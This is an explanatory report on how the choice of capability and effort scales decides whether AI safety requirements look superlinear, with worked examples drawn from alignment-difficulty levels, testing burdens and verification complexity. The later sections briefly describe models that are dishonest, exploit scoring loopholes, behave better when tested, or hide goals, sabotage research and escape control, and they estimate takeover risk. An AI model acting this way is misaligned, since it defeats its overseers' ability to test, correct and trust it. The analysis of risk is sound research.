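# How the choice of units affects the claim that AI safety requirements grow faster than capability

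## What the claim says and how its terms can be measured

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, through accident, or because a system pursues ends its developers did not intend. Many people in the field believe that each advance in capability requires more additional safety work than the one before. They call the requirement "superlinear", "convex" or "exponential". These terms describe the shape of a curve that plots safety effort against capability, and that shape depends on the scales chosen for the axes.

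Suppose three AI systems need 10, 20 and 40 researcher-years of safety work before they are safe enough to release. One laboratory measures their capability by an index that combines many tests. Another measures it by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that each system completes half the time.

| System | Index score | Task length (hours) | Safety work required (researcher-years) |
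|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 140 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 150 | 16 | 40 |

The step from system 1 to system 2 takes one researcher-year per index point and the step from system 2 to system 3 takes two, so the curve plotted against the index bends upward. The same two steps take about 3.3 and then 1.7 researcher-years per hour of task length, so the curve plotted against task length bends downward. Both laboratories rank the systems in the same order and are looking at the same work. The relation between the two capability columns is plausible. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes an index of this kind, observed that when the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of task length. The table has the same ratio, with ten points corresponding to two doublings.

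### Required effort at a fixed standard

Let C stand for a system's capability on some chosen capability scale. The required safety effort, R(C), is the least effort that keeps the risk from a system of capability C at or below a stated level. That level is the safety standard. If ρ(C, E) is the risk that remains after a developer has put effort E into the system, and s is the standard, then

$$R(C) = \min\{E : \rho(C, E) \le s\}.$$

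The standard has to stay fixed as C varies, or the curve would combine the effects of a harder problem and a stricter standard. Different standards can give curves with different shapes. R(C) also depends on the methods available at the time, since a better technique can lower the whole curve.

A fixed level of risk differs from a fixed error rate because it allows fewer failures as each one does more damage. Suppose a developer tolerates expected damage of a million dollars a year. If each failure of an early system costs 10,000 dollars, the developer can accept a hundred failures a year. If each failure of a later system costs a million dollars, it can accept only one. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) remarks that models have become better aligned (better at doing what their developers intend) as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.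 That is good news under a fixed error rate but not under a fixed level of risk.

R(C) also differs from the effort developers actually put in. A company may use 30 researcher-years where 20 would be enough, or use 20 where the standard requires 40 and release a riskier system. Safety budgets that grow faster than capability could therefore reflect a convex requirement, a company making up for earlier neglect, or a company with more money. Inferring R(C) from spending requires knowing that the developer met the standard and that less effort would have failed to meet it. The second condition is harder to establish because developers rarely test whether less effort would be enough.

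R(C) may not be finite for every C. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* sorts the possible answers to its title into ten levels, and level 10 is the case in which aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle. No amount of effort would then be enough, and the curve would stop at some capability rather than bend.

### Four readings of "superlinear"

A requirement is convex when each unit of capability takes more additional effort than the one before. For a smooth curve, this means the second derivative is positive, R″(C) > 0. Convexity describes only how the increments change, so the total effort can be small or large.

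Elasticity compares percentages. It is the percentage rise in required effort for a one percent rise in capability:

$$\varepsilon(C) = \frac{C}{R}\,\frac{dR}{dC}.$$

In its strict sense, "superlinear" means an elasticity above 1, so effort grows more than in proportion to capability. Equivalently, effort per unit of capability, R/C, rises as capability grows.

An exponential requirement has the form R = ae^{kC}, where R is the safety effort required, C is capability, and a and k are positive. Equal steps in capability multiply the effort by the same factor. The curve is convex everywhere, but its elasticity is kC, so effort grows proportionally less than capability while C is below 1/k.

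People also use "superlinear" for required effort that rises by more each year than it did the year before. Whether it does depends on how fast capability is growing as well as on R(C). If capability doubles every year and required effort is proportional to it, the requirement could go from 10 to 20, 40 and then 80. The yearly increases grow, even though the graph of required effort against capability is a straight line.

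For a pure power law, R = aC^b, the elasticity is b at every point, and the curve is convex exactly when b exceeds 1. This may be why people so often treat convexity and an elasticity above 1 as the same thing. But with a fixed requirement added, a curve can be convex while its elasticity is below 1. This happens at small values of C in R = 50 + C², where the 50 might represent a standing team that any developer needs before building anything.

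| C | R | Effort added by the next unit | R/C | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 3 | 51.0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 75 | 11 | 15.0 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 99 | 15 | 14.1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 150 | 21 | 15.0 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 450 | 41 | 22.5 | 1.78 |

The curve S = 50 + C² is convex throughout because its second derivative is 2 everywhere. Its elasticity is 2C²/(50 + C²), which exceeds 1 only when C is above about 7.07. Two analysts with the same data up to C = 7 could therefore both be right if one reported that the safety required per unit of capability was falling and the other reported that each added unit of capability required more additional safety than the last.

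The same function, 50 + C², is not exponential, because raising capability from 10 to 20 multiplies the required effort by 3, while raising it from 20 to 30 multiplies it by only 2.1. The required effort also doesn't have to accelerate over time. If capability grows as the square root of the number of years t, then C² = t and the required effort is 50 + t, which rises by the same amount every year.

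An elasticity above 1 does not imply convexity either. Suppose that systems below C = 4 need no safety work and that R = √C − 2 from there on. Each further unit of capability then adds less effort than the one before, so the curve is concave above C = 4. Yet between C = 9 and C = 16, effort rises by 100 percent, from 1 to 2, while capability rises by 78 percent.

Published claims differ in strength. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that alignment becomes more difficult as systems become more intelligent, which means only that R rises. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that the time needed to verify a system's safety grows exponentially, in the strict sense, above a threshold of "expressiveness", a formal measure of what the system can represent.

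*How difficult is AI Alignment?* makes the claim in several different forms. It says the same amount of progress takes much more effort at level 7 than at level 3, which is a statement about increments. The ten levels measure how hard alignment might turn out to be, not how capable a system is. It also says that the effort of checking the result rises "exponentially", and that in bad cases harder tasks need disproportionately more complex training feedback, which sounds like an elasticity above 1. The essay also imagines a graph with feedback complexity on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, and treats a steep curve as the hard case, which would be right only if the axes were swapped.

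### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether any of these statements has a definite meaning depends on the kind of scale each axis uses. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorts scales by the changes one can make to their numbers while the scale still serves its purpose.

An ordinal scale records only order. Places in a race, for example, show who finished ahead of whom but not by how much. Applying any increasing function to the numbers preserves their order, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 10, 500. Replacing a measure in this way is called rescaling.

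An interval scale also fixes the relative size of differences. Celsius is an interval scale, and converting it to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so 10, 20 and 30 degrees become 50, 68 and 86. The two gaps are still equal, but the second temperature is no longer twice the first, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale.

A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero. The only way to change its units is to multiply by a constant, as in converting inches to centimetres, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

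As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates it, the rule Stevens drew from this is that one should use only statistics that remain valid after a change between inches and centimetres, since both units are equally legitimate. For the claims about safety effort, the rule gives the following minimum requirements.

| Statement | Capability axis | Effort axis |
|---|---|---|
| Effort rises with capability | ordinal | ordinal |
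| Convex | interval | interval |
| Elasticity above 1 | ratio | ratio |
| Exponential | interval | ratio |
| Accelerating over calendar time | not used; dates take its place | interval |

Elasticity is the most demanding measure because percentage changes are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. In the opening example, the index rises from 130 to 140, or 7.7 percent, while effort doubles, so effort rises 13 percent for each 1 percent rise in capability. If the makers of the index had subtracted 100 from every score, the same step would be from 30 to 40, a 33 percent rise, and effort would rise 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in capability. Task length has a true zero, so going from 1 hour to 4 is a fourfold increase whether it is measured in hours or minutes.

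Stevens conceded that psychologists who computed averages on ordinal scales often got fruitful results, and he thought a ban would probably do no good. But he warned that such results are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. A large part of the dispute here is about how unequal the steps are on scales of AI capability.

### Measures of capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is a ratio scale, but it measures what went into the model rather than what the model can do, and the two can grow at different rates. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the developer Anthropic in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on the company's capability index had been growing at about 1.9 times their earlier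 rate since October 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. The scale has a zero, but a model that scores zero on a hard test may still be very capable. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a short table of scale types based on Stevens's work, lists raw scores as ordinal, along with street numbers. *AI Measurement Science* criticizes the fact that people often design benchmarks without any formal notion of validity, reliability or calibration.

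The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to do better by putting many benchmarks on one scale; Epoch AI has used 41 of them. The statistical model behind it gives each AI model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and predicts the score as

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big),$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions as they were, and so does stretching both while shrinking the slopes to match. This is the freedom of an interval scale, though it holds only for somebody who has already accepted that formula. Epoch AI uses up the freedom by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, a model of 2025, at 150, much as Celsius fixed the freezing and boiling points of water. It describes the index as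 linear, so that in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI.

Epoch AI's data show that a benchmark and the index can space the same models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-3 mini and GPT-5 are almost exactly ten points apart on the index, at about 130, 140 and 150. On a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils, they score 7, 78 and 87 percent, so the larger gap is between the first two models. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, they score 1, 6 and 25 percent, and the larger gap is between the last two.

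*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the task horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length here means the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The result measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long the model works. Most of the tasks are in software.

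Hours have a true zero and form a ratio scale, but equal ratios of hours do not always correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

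The values also depend on the set of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The uncertainty is wide at the top of the range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

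Revenue is what customers pay to use a model. It is measured in dollars, on a ratio scale, and has the advantage of covering every kind of task people will pay for. But it also changes with prices, marketing and competition, so it can rise without any increase in the model's capability.

### Measures of effort

Researcher-years measure safety effort by how many people work on safety and for how long. The unit is easy to understand and has a true zero, but it treats a beginner's year and an expert's year as equal and leaves out computation. Compute can also measure safety effort, by counting the operations used to test a model, train it to behave well, or run a second model that monitors it. Replacing people with automated checks lowers safety effort measured in researcher-years and raises it measured in compute.

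Money can measure labor and hardware together, but the result depends on wages and hardware costs. METR has made such a conversion for capability work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated the human effort behind a one percent gain in the training speed of a small language model at about 16 hours. At 150 dollars an hour, METR put the cost at roughly 2,500 dollars, a figure it calls very uncertain.

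Each of the three can be a yearly flow or a cumulative stock, and the choice affects the shape of the curve. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, each one unit more capable than the last, and the work required in the first three years is 10, 20 and 30 researcher-years. Plotted against capability, the yearly requirement is a straight line, but the cumulative total is 10, 30 and 60, which is convex. A flow suits work that a developer must repeat for every model, such as testing before release, while a stock suits research whose results stay useful, because the safety of the latest model rests on everything learned so far.

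### Three positions

Some hold that more capable systems bring harder kinds of problems, so safety effort would grow ever faster on any reasonable measure of capability. Others answer that the curve's shape comes from the choice of scale, because existing capability scales do little more than rank systems, and an increasing rescaling can turn a convex curve into a concave one. A third group would measure safety and capability by the same input, such as money, and ask whether the safety tax rises as systems improve. The safety tax is the ratio of safety investment to capability investment needed to meet the standard.

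## The case that safety requirements grow faster than capability

People who think safety requirements grow faster than capability point to the methods that alignment may need, the damage a failure could do, the computation it takes to check a system, and the behavior of recent models. The units for capability and effort differ from one argument to the next, so the arguments could all be right without describing the same relationship between the two.

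### The alignment difficulty scale

In a Twitter thread, Chris Olah of Anthropic described a range of scenarios, from alignment being very easy to it being impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turned that range into a numbered scale. Each level is defined by the technique that would suffice to align an AI system powerful enough to transform society.

| Level | What would be enough |
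|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, with no reckless goals |
| 2 | Training on people's ratings of the model's behavior |
| 3 | Adding ratings from an AI that imitates human judgment |
| 4 | Methods that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | The same, with AI systems helping to improve the supervision |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects the model's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems |
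| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments come too late or are too dangerous |
| 9 | A different kind of AI in place of deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

The main change comes after level 3. Up to that point, good behavior is good evidence of alignment. From level 4 on, the assumption is that a system able to earn perfect ratings from people has probably learned to show its raters what they want to see. Developers then need a different kind of evidence, which takes more resources to produce.

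The 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, explains why. At the low levels, a developer can check its work with tests of truthfulness and counts of refused requests, but at the high levels, even long, realistic simulations of deployment combined with inspection of the model's internals might give false assurance. Researchers also have less to learn from at the high levels. They can study the failures of current systems directly, but they have to study failures that have not yet appeared by building toy models, which may be unrepresentative.

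The essay's claim that verification effort rises "exponentially" is hard to take literally, because the levels are ordinal. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* acknowledges this and says there are probably big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Splitting level 6 into three levels would make the effort rise more slowly per level, though the total work would be the same.

The scale must also be linked to capability before it can support a claim about R(C), because a world at level 3 may never reach level 4. The only link is a conjecture that GPT-4 needed something between levels 2 and 3 and that GPT-4.5, which did not exist at the time, might need level 5. Capability is therefore measured in model generations, and effort in unspecified amounts of time and investment.

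The idea of a jump survives these problems. If there is a capability at which good behavior stops being good evidence, the required effort rises abruptly there, and smoothly stretching or squeezing the axis doesn't remove the jump. But a jump doesn't make the curve convex, since the curve could be flat on both sides of it. And with only a handful of models to plot, a jump would look much like a steep slope.

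### Stakes and the burden of testing

Under a fixed level of risk, failures have to become rarer as they do more damage. Safety engineers express such limits with an F-N curve, a graph of how often accidents that kill N or more people happen, or how often a regulator will tolerate them. In simplified form, with damage in place of deaths, the limit is

$$p = \frac{k}{D^a},$$

where p is the tolerated probability of failure, D is the damage a failure does, k sets the overall strictness, and a sets how quickly tolerance falls as damage grows. When a = 1, the expected damage pD stays constant, which is the rule the developer in the previous section followed. When a = 2, a failure that does ten times the damage has to be a hundred times rarer.

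Now suppose the developer wants to show by testing that its system meets the limit. It runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. The largest value it cannot rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

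For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred clean trials therefore show a failure rate below about 1 percent. Setting 3/n equal to the tolerated probability gives the number of trials the developer needs:

$$n \approx \frac{3D^a}{k}.$$

The table below assumes that the developer tolerates a failure rate of 1 in 100 when a failure costs a million dollars, and that each ten-point increase on a capability index multiplies the damage from a failure by ten.

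| Index | Damage per failure | Clean trials, a = 1 | Clean trials, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | $1 million | 300 | 300 |
| 140 | $10 million | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 150 | $100 million | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |

With a = 1, each additional million dollars of damage adds 300 trials, so the testing burden is linear in damage. With a = 2, each additional million adds an average of 3,300 trials over the first step and 33,000 over the next, so the burden is convex. Both columns grow exponentially with the index. Even with a = 0.5, which makes the burden concave in damage, the number of trials would grow by a factor of about 3.2 for every ten points on the index.

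Capability here means the damage a failure can do, and effort means the number of clean trials. Trials convert into compute or money at a constant rate only if every trial uses the same amount, which probably won't be true. In the report's opening example, task length quadrupled with every ten index points. If trials lengthened at the same rate, total testing time would grow fortyfold per ten-point step when a = 1, rather than tenfold.

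*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, puts the rate of fatal accidents in modern commercial flying at about one in 16 million flights. By the formula above, demonstrating this rate through trials alone would take about 48 million flights without a fatal accident. Airlines reached that rate through decades of service instead. Barak notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by roughly two orders of magnitude, and he doesn't expect AI developers to have that long. He also thinks AI is harder to test, because there is no single outcome to track, as there is with safe landings.

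The formula may understate the testing burden. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5 percent chance of completing the trials without a failure, and one that is ten times safer still fails the test about a quarter of the time. The trials also have to resemble real use, and the testers have to recognize failures. No number of trials is enough if a system behaves better whenever it detects a test.

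One weakness of the argument is that the convexity in damage depends on a being greater than 1, and that choice in one sense changes the standard. In the table, the developer with a = 1 always tolerates an expected loss of 10,000 dollars per trial, while the developer with a = 2 tolerates 10,000 dollars, then 1,000, then 100. Some people will regard this as a fixed policy of extra caution about large disasters. Others will say that the standard became stricter as capability rose, in which case part of the curve's bend comes from the standard rather than the difficulty of the problem.

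The exponential shape depends on a different assumption, that equal steps on the index multiply damage by a constant factor. Nobody has established this for any existing index. A developer can also limit damage directly, for example by denying an AI access to payment systems or laboratories, in which case D rises more slowly than capability.

Finally, n measures how much of one kind of evidence is needed. A developer might keep risk within the standard, which is all that R(C) requires, without being able to prove it statistically. The derivation is best read as a claim about how much testing is needed for assurance. It makes a strong case that this amount grows at least in proportion to the stakes, since few people would defend tolerating more expected damage from more dangerous systems.

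### Verification and expressiveness

Testing covers only a sample of a system's behavior, while a proof of safety would cover all of it. Yao's *The Alignment Trap* examines how much computation such a proof requires. It shows that when a system's expressiveness, m, is above a threshold, checking whether the system is safe is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to show that a system is unsafe, and it can be checked quickly. Confirming that a system is safe may require ruling out every possible counterexample, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

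The proof turns a problem in logic into a safety problem. Given a formula with m variables, each true or false, one can build a system that reads their values as input. The system acts safely if the values make the formula true and causes a catastrophe otherwise, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations. That is about a thousand combinations when m is 10, a million when m is 20 and a trillion when m is 40. A single bad combination corresponds to an error rate of 1 in 2^m, so the result applies when the tolerated error rate is below that.

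Yao combines this with the argument from stakes. Citing F-N curves, he assumes that society tolerates less error as capability grows. He also assumes that expressiveness grows with capability. As capability grows, developers would therefore have to verify smaller error rates in systems that are harder to verify. He concludes that any finite budget is too small for this beyond some level of capability.

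Yao measures capability by m and effort in computing steps, and his conclusion is sensitive to both units. His definition makes m the number of separate inputs to which a system can give any pattern of responses, but his proof makes m the number of binary digits in a single input. Because m binary digits give 2^m separate inputs, checking every input takes 2^m steps if m counts digits, which is an exponential burden, but only m steps if m counts inputs, which is a linear one.

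The paper also does not connect m to any ordinary measure of capability. Suppose m rose by one every time training compute doubled. Then 2^m would be proportional to compute, and so would a safety burden that grows as 2^m. If m itself were proportional to compute, the same burden would grow exponentially with compute. The theorem provides no basis for choosing between these two assumptions.

The argument also depends heavily on the demand for certainty. The paper counts a system as safe only if someone has proved that no possible input leads to catastrophe. A developer willing to accept 95 percent confidence could use random trials instead, and the number needed for a fixed error rate doesn't depend on m. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and software can run many of them in parallel. Yao places error rates below one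 in a million in the "death valley" of safety requirements, where practice demands more than anyone can verify. That seems too pessimistic for random failures. His better reply is that failures may not be random, since an attacker, or a capable system pursuing its own ends, can search for the rare input that causes harm.

The hard cases in the proof are systems constructed to be hard. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Yao's theorem among several worst-case results that limit the prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, but cautions that these results don't make every restricted system or every safety property hard to verify. This matters for R(C) because a developer can choose to build a system that is easy to check.

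Yao's preprint says that formal verification of its main theorems was still in progress, and at least one of its other results has a faulty proof. That result is that systems which stay safe by some fixed margin have "measure zero", meaning that a random choice of parameters would almost never produce one. The proof treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the parameters. But if a system's margin is larger than required, continuity implies that all systems with sufficiently close parameters also have a large enough margin, and together they take up more than zero volume. *The Specification Trap* (2025) repeats the measure-zero claim without raising this problem.

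Other papers also support the claim that verification is hard. Großmann lists older results, including a 2017 proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) contains a related theorem that no general procedure for certifying the safety of highly expressive systems can be infallible, complete and tractable. For a fixed finite system, an answer exists, but finding it can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. The theorem does not rule out a procedure that is occasionally wrong or that refuses to certify some safe systems, and most engineering standards accept one or both of these limitations.

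*The Specification Trap* instead attributes the intractability to checking a system against a fixed list of requirements. It suggests that a specification open to revision might behave differently, but leaves unresolved whether it would be any easier to verify.

### Recent models and the growth of risk

The remaining arguments start from observed trends and forecasts. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* holds that alignment is improving, but too little for the rising stakes. Models have improved on several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications. But in early 2026 they were still vulnerable to adversarial attack, they were sometimes dishonest, and they exploited loopholes in the way developers scored them. Barak adds that alignment work used to deal mostly with a single model in a single conversation and now has to cover large numbers of agents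 acting together.

He also suggests why the curve may have been gentler than many people feared. Alignment has kept improving even though models have passed the point at which people can reliably supervise all their work. He connects this with how little models scheme or collude, which lets developers use one model to monitor another. If models began to scheme, he warns, even measuring their alignment would become hard. That would be the kind of jump the difficulty scale describes, occurring when an easy method stopped working.

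Barak is mainly concerned with the gap between the alignment models have and the alignment they need. That gap can widen even when the requirement grows linearly, if effort or its results grow more slowly. His graphs are sketches without data, so they don't establish the shape of the requirement either. One way to supply units is to assume that every tenfold rise in capability requires cutting the error rate by a factor of c. The number of clean trials required then rises by the same factor, and its elasticity with respect to capability is the base-10 logarithm of c. The elasticity is 0.3 if c is 2, 1 if c is 10, and 2 if c is 100. The requirement is therefore superlinear only if c is greater than 10, and the sketches don't specify c.

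In his earlier essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that developers should always devote a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of their compute to safety research, monitoring and mitigation. If a fixed fraction is enough, required effort grows in proportion to total compute, an elasticity of 1. Barak allows for a high fraction, since monitoring a system might take more compute than running it. So someone can believe that safety is falling behind and needs far more resources without believing that the requirement grows faster than compute.

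Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* explains why the risk itself may rise steeply. A model that can do more reasoning out of sight is more likely to develop goals that conflict with its developer's and to hide them. Companies also give more capable models more work, more access and less supervision, because doing so is productive. And a more capable model is more likely to succeed if it tries to sabotage research or escape control. If the total risk is roughly the product of these factors, its elasticity with respect to capability is roughly the sum of theirs. For example, if three factors each grew in proportion to capability, the risk would have an elasticity of 3.

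The post gives guesses, which it calls very uncertain, for the risk when a company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. It expresses this risk as an equivalent chance of AI taking over the world. The estimates are 0.25 percent for systems that speed up AI research and development threefold, about 5 percent for systems that speed it up tenfold, and 25 percent for systems just capable enough to automate it fully. Between threefold and tenfold, the estimated risk rises by a factor of 20 while the speed-up rises by a factor of about 3.3, so the average elasticity is roughly 2.5.

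These estimates measure capability as the speed-up of AI research, but their vertical axis shows risk rather than effort. Converting risk into effort requires an assumption about how much work it takes to reduce risk. Suppose the standard is a 0.1 percent chance of takeover. Under one assumption, each halving of the risk takes 10 researcher-years. Under the other, reducing the risk by a factor of N takes N researcher-years.

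| System | Unmitigated risk | Reduction needed | Effort if each halving costs 10 researcher-years | Effort in proportion to the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold speed-up | 0.25% | 2.5 times | 13 | 2.5 |
| Tenfold speed-up | 5% | 50 times | 56 | 50 |
| Full automation | 25% | 250 times | 80 | 250 |

If each halving of risk takes the same effort, moving from a tenfold speed-up to full automation takes about half as much additional effort as the step before it. If effort is proportional to the factor by which risk is reduced, it takes about four times as much. The same guesses about risk therefore support either a slowing or an accelerating growth in safety requirements from one step to the next. Testing fits the proportional case, because showing that a failure is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. Whether the effort of training, monitoring and containment also fits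 it is a separate empirical question.

All of these arguments assume that developers keep putting effort into safety as systems improve. The usual reply is that some problems, once solved, need very little further work. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* considers the extreme case of a technique that "scales indefinitely", meaning it would keep working however intelligent the system became. Most of the effort would then go into developing the technique, and the total would barely rise with capability after that. The essay also cites Jan Leike and colleagues, who think that no such technique is known, but that a technique good enough to align an automated alignment researcher would suffice.

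Barak doubts that a single insight will solve AI safety, and he compares it to computer security, where solutions spread slowly even after the research is finished. In 1996, experts knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used method for checking that data is unaltered. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

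## The case that the curve's shape comes from the choice of scale

Rescaling capability can turn any smooth, steadily rising requirement into a straight line, a convex curve or a concave one. People who attribute the curve's shape to the choice of scale conclude that a convex curve shows nothing definite about safety until someone gives a reason to prefer one scale.

### Rescaling capability

Let x be one measure of capability and R(x) the required effort, with R′ > 0, so that a more capable system always needs more. A second measure, y = g(x), ranks the systems in the same order, so g′ > 0 as well. By the chain rule, the slope of effort against the new measure is

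$$\frac{dR}{dy} = \frac{R'}{g'}.$$

To differentiate again with respect to y, differentiate with respect to x and divide by g′ once more:

$$\frac{d^2R}{dy^2} = \frac{1}{g'}\,\frac{d}{dx}\!\left(\frac{R'}{g'}\right) = \frac{R'' - R'\,g''/g'}{(g')^2}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the numerator decides the sign. The requirement is convex in y exactly where

$$\frac{R''}{R'} > \frac{g''}{g'}.$$

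Each side of the inequality is the proportional rate at which a slope grows as x increases. Effort curves upward on the new scale only if its slope against x grows proportionally faster than the new scale's slope against x.

In the report's opening example, effort doubles and task length quadruples with every ten index points. Smooth curves through the three systems are R = 10 × 2^((x−130)/10) for effort and g = 4^((x−130)/10) for task length in hours, where x is the index score. R″/R′ is then (ln 2)/10, or about 0.069, and g″/g′ is (ln 4)/10, or about 0.139. The effort curve bends upward against the index because the first ratio is positive. It bends downward against hours, y, where it follows R = 10√y, because the first ratio is smaller than the second. If task length had only doubled with every ten points, the graph against hours would have been a straight line, and if it had grown by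 50% with every ten points, the graph would have been convex.

An analyst can produce any of the three shapes from the same three systems by choosing how to measure capability. Each row of the table uses a different increasing function of the effort required as the measure.

| New capability scale | Values for the three systems | Effort per unit, first step | Effort per unit, second step | Shape |
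|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10, 20, 40 | 1 | 1 | straight |
| log₂(R/10) | 0, 1, 2 | 10 | 20 | convex |
| (R/10)² | 1, 4, 16 | 3.3 | 1.7 | concave |

The first scale is clearly contrived, since it measures a system's capability by the safety work it needs. But the third row reproduces the task lengths in hours, and the second reproduces the index except for its zero point and unit size. We can't tell a contrived scale from a reasonable one by the calculation alone.

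Where more capability requires no extra effort, the curve stays flat on every scale, so rescaling cannot straighten every curve. Straightening a steep curve takes a drastic change of scale. If effort grows exponentially in x, the new scale must also grow exponentially in x, as it does in Yao's argument when one counts a system's possible inputs instead of the digits in each input.

If g is concave, g″/g′ is negative, so a requirement that is convex in x must also be convex in y. The logarithm is concave, so a requirement that is convex in training compute is also convex in the logarithm of compute, but one that is convex in the logarithm may not be convex in compute. Convexity in compute is therefore a stronger finding than convexity on a scale where every tenfold increase in compute counts as one equal step.

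### Rescaling effort

The vertical axis is open to the same treatment. Let z = h(R) be another measure of effort, with h′ > 0. Then

$$\frac{d^2z}{dx^2} = h'(R)\,R'' + h''(R)\,(R')^2.$$

A convex h adds upward bend to the curve, and a concave h reduces it. Suppose three systems, equally spaced in capability, need 10, 20 and 28 researcher-years. The increases are 10 and then 8, so the requirement is concave. Now suppose safety researchers are scarce and pay rises with hiring, so that R researcher-years cost R²/50, in millions of dollars. The three systems then cost 2, 8 and about 15.7 million dollars. The increases are 6 and then about 7.7 million, so the same requirement is convex when measured in dollars.

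Logarithmic axes, which are common on charts of AI progress, can make superlinear growth look linear or even sublinear. If the required effort R follows a power law in capability C, R = aC^b, then ln R = ln a + b ln C, which is concave in C for any positive b. A requirement that grows with the cube of capability therefore flattens as capability increases on a chart with a logarithmic effort axis and an ordinary capability axis. With logarithms on both axes, it becomes a straight line with a slope of 3, and readers can tell it is superlinear only because the slope is greater than 1.

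### What survives a change of scale

Not every change of scale does this much damage. The table covers changes to the capability axis, with k and p positive.

| Change | Example | Convexity | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New unit, y = kx | hours to minutes | kept | kept |
| New zero, y = x + c | subtracting 100 from an index | kept | changes |
| Power, y = x^p | hours to the square root of hours | can change | divided by p |
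| Any increasing function | index score to task length | can change | can change |

Moving the zero multiplies the elasticity by (x + c)/x. Raising the capability measure to a power can also alter convexity, though a power law remains a power law with a different exponent. If one analyst measures capability by x and finds R = x^1.5, a second who measures it by y = x² finds R = y^0.75. The first calls the requirement superlinear and the second calls it sublinear.

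In the last row, the order of the systems stays the same, and so does the system at which two curves cross. If human review takes less effort than automated monitoring to make weak systems safe, and more effort for strong ones, then the two methods take equal effort for some system in between. It is the same system whether a chart labels it 140 points or 4 hours. The effort that each system needs also stays the same when only the capability axis changes. System 3 takes 40 researcher-years in both laboratories, so an argument about units is no reason to expect it to take little effort.

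### Forgetting and test scores

Psychologists met the same problem in experiments on memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment that tests recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions. The share of correct answers drops in both conditions, but it drops further in the second. Researchers would typically conclude that people forget faster in the second condition.

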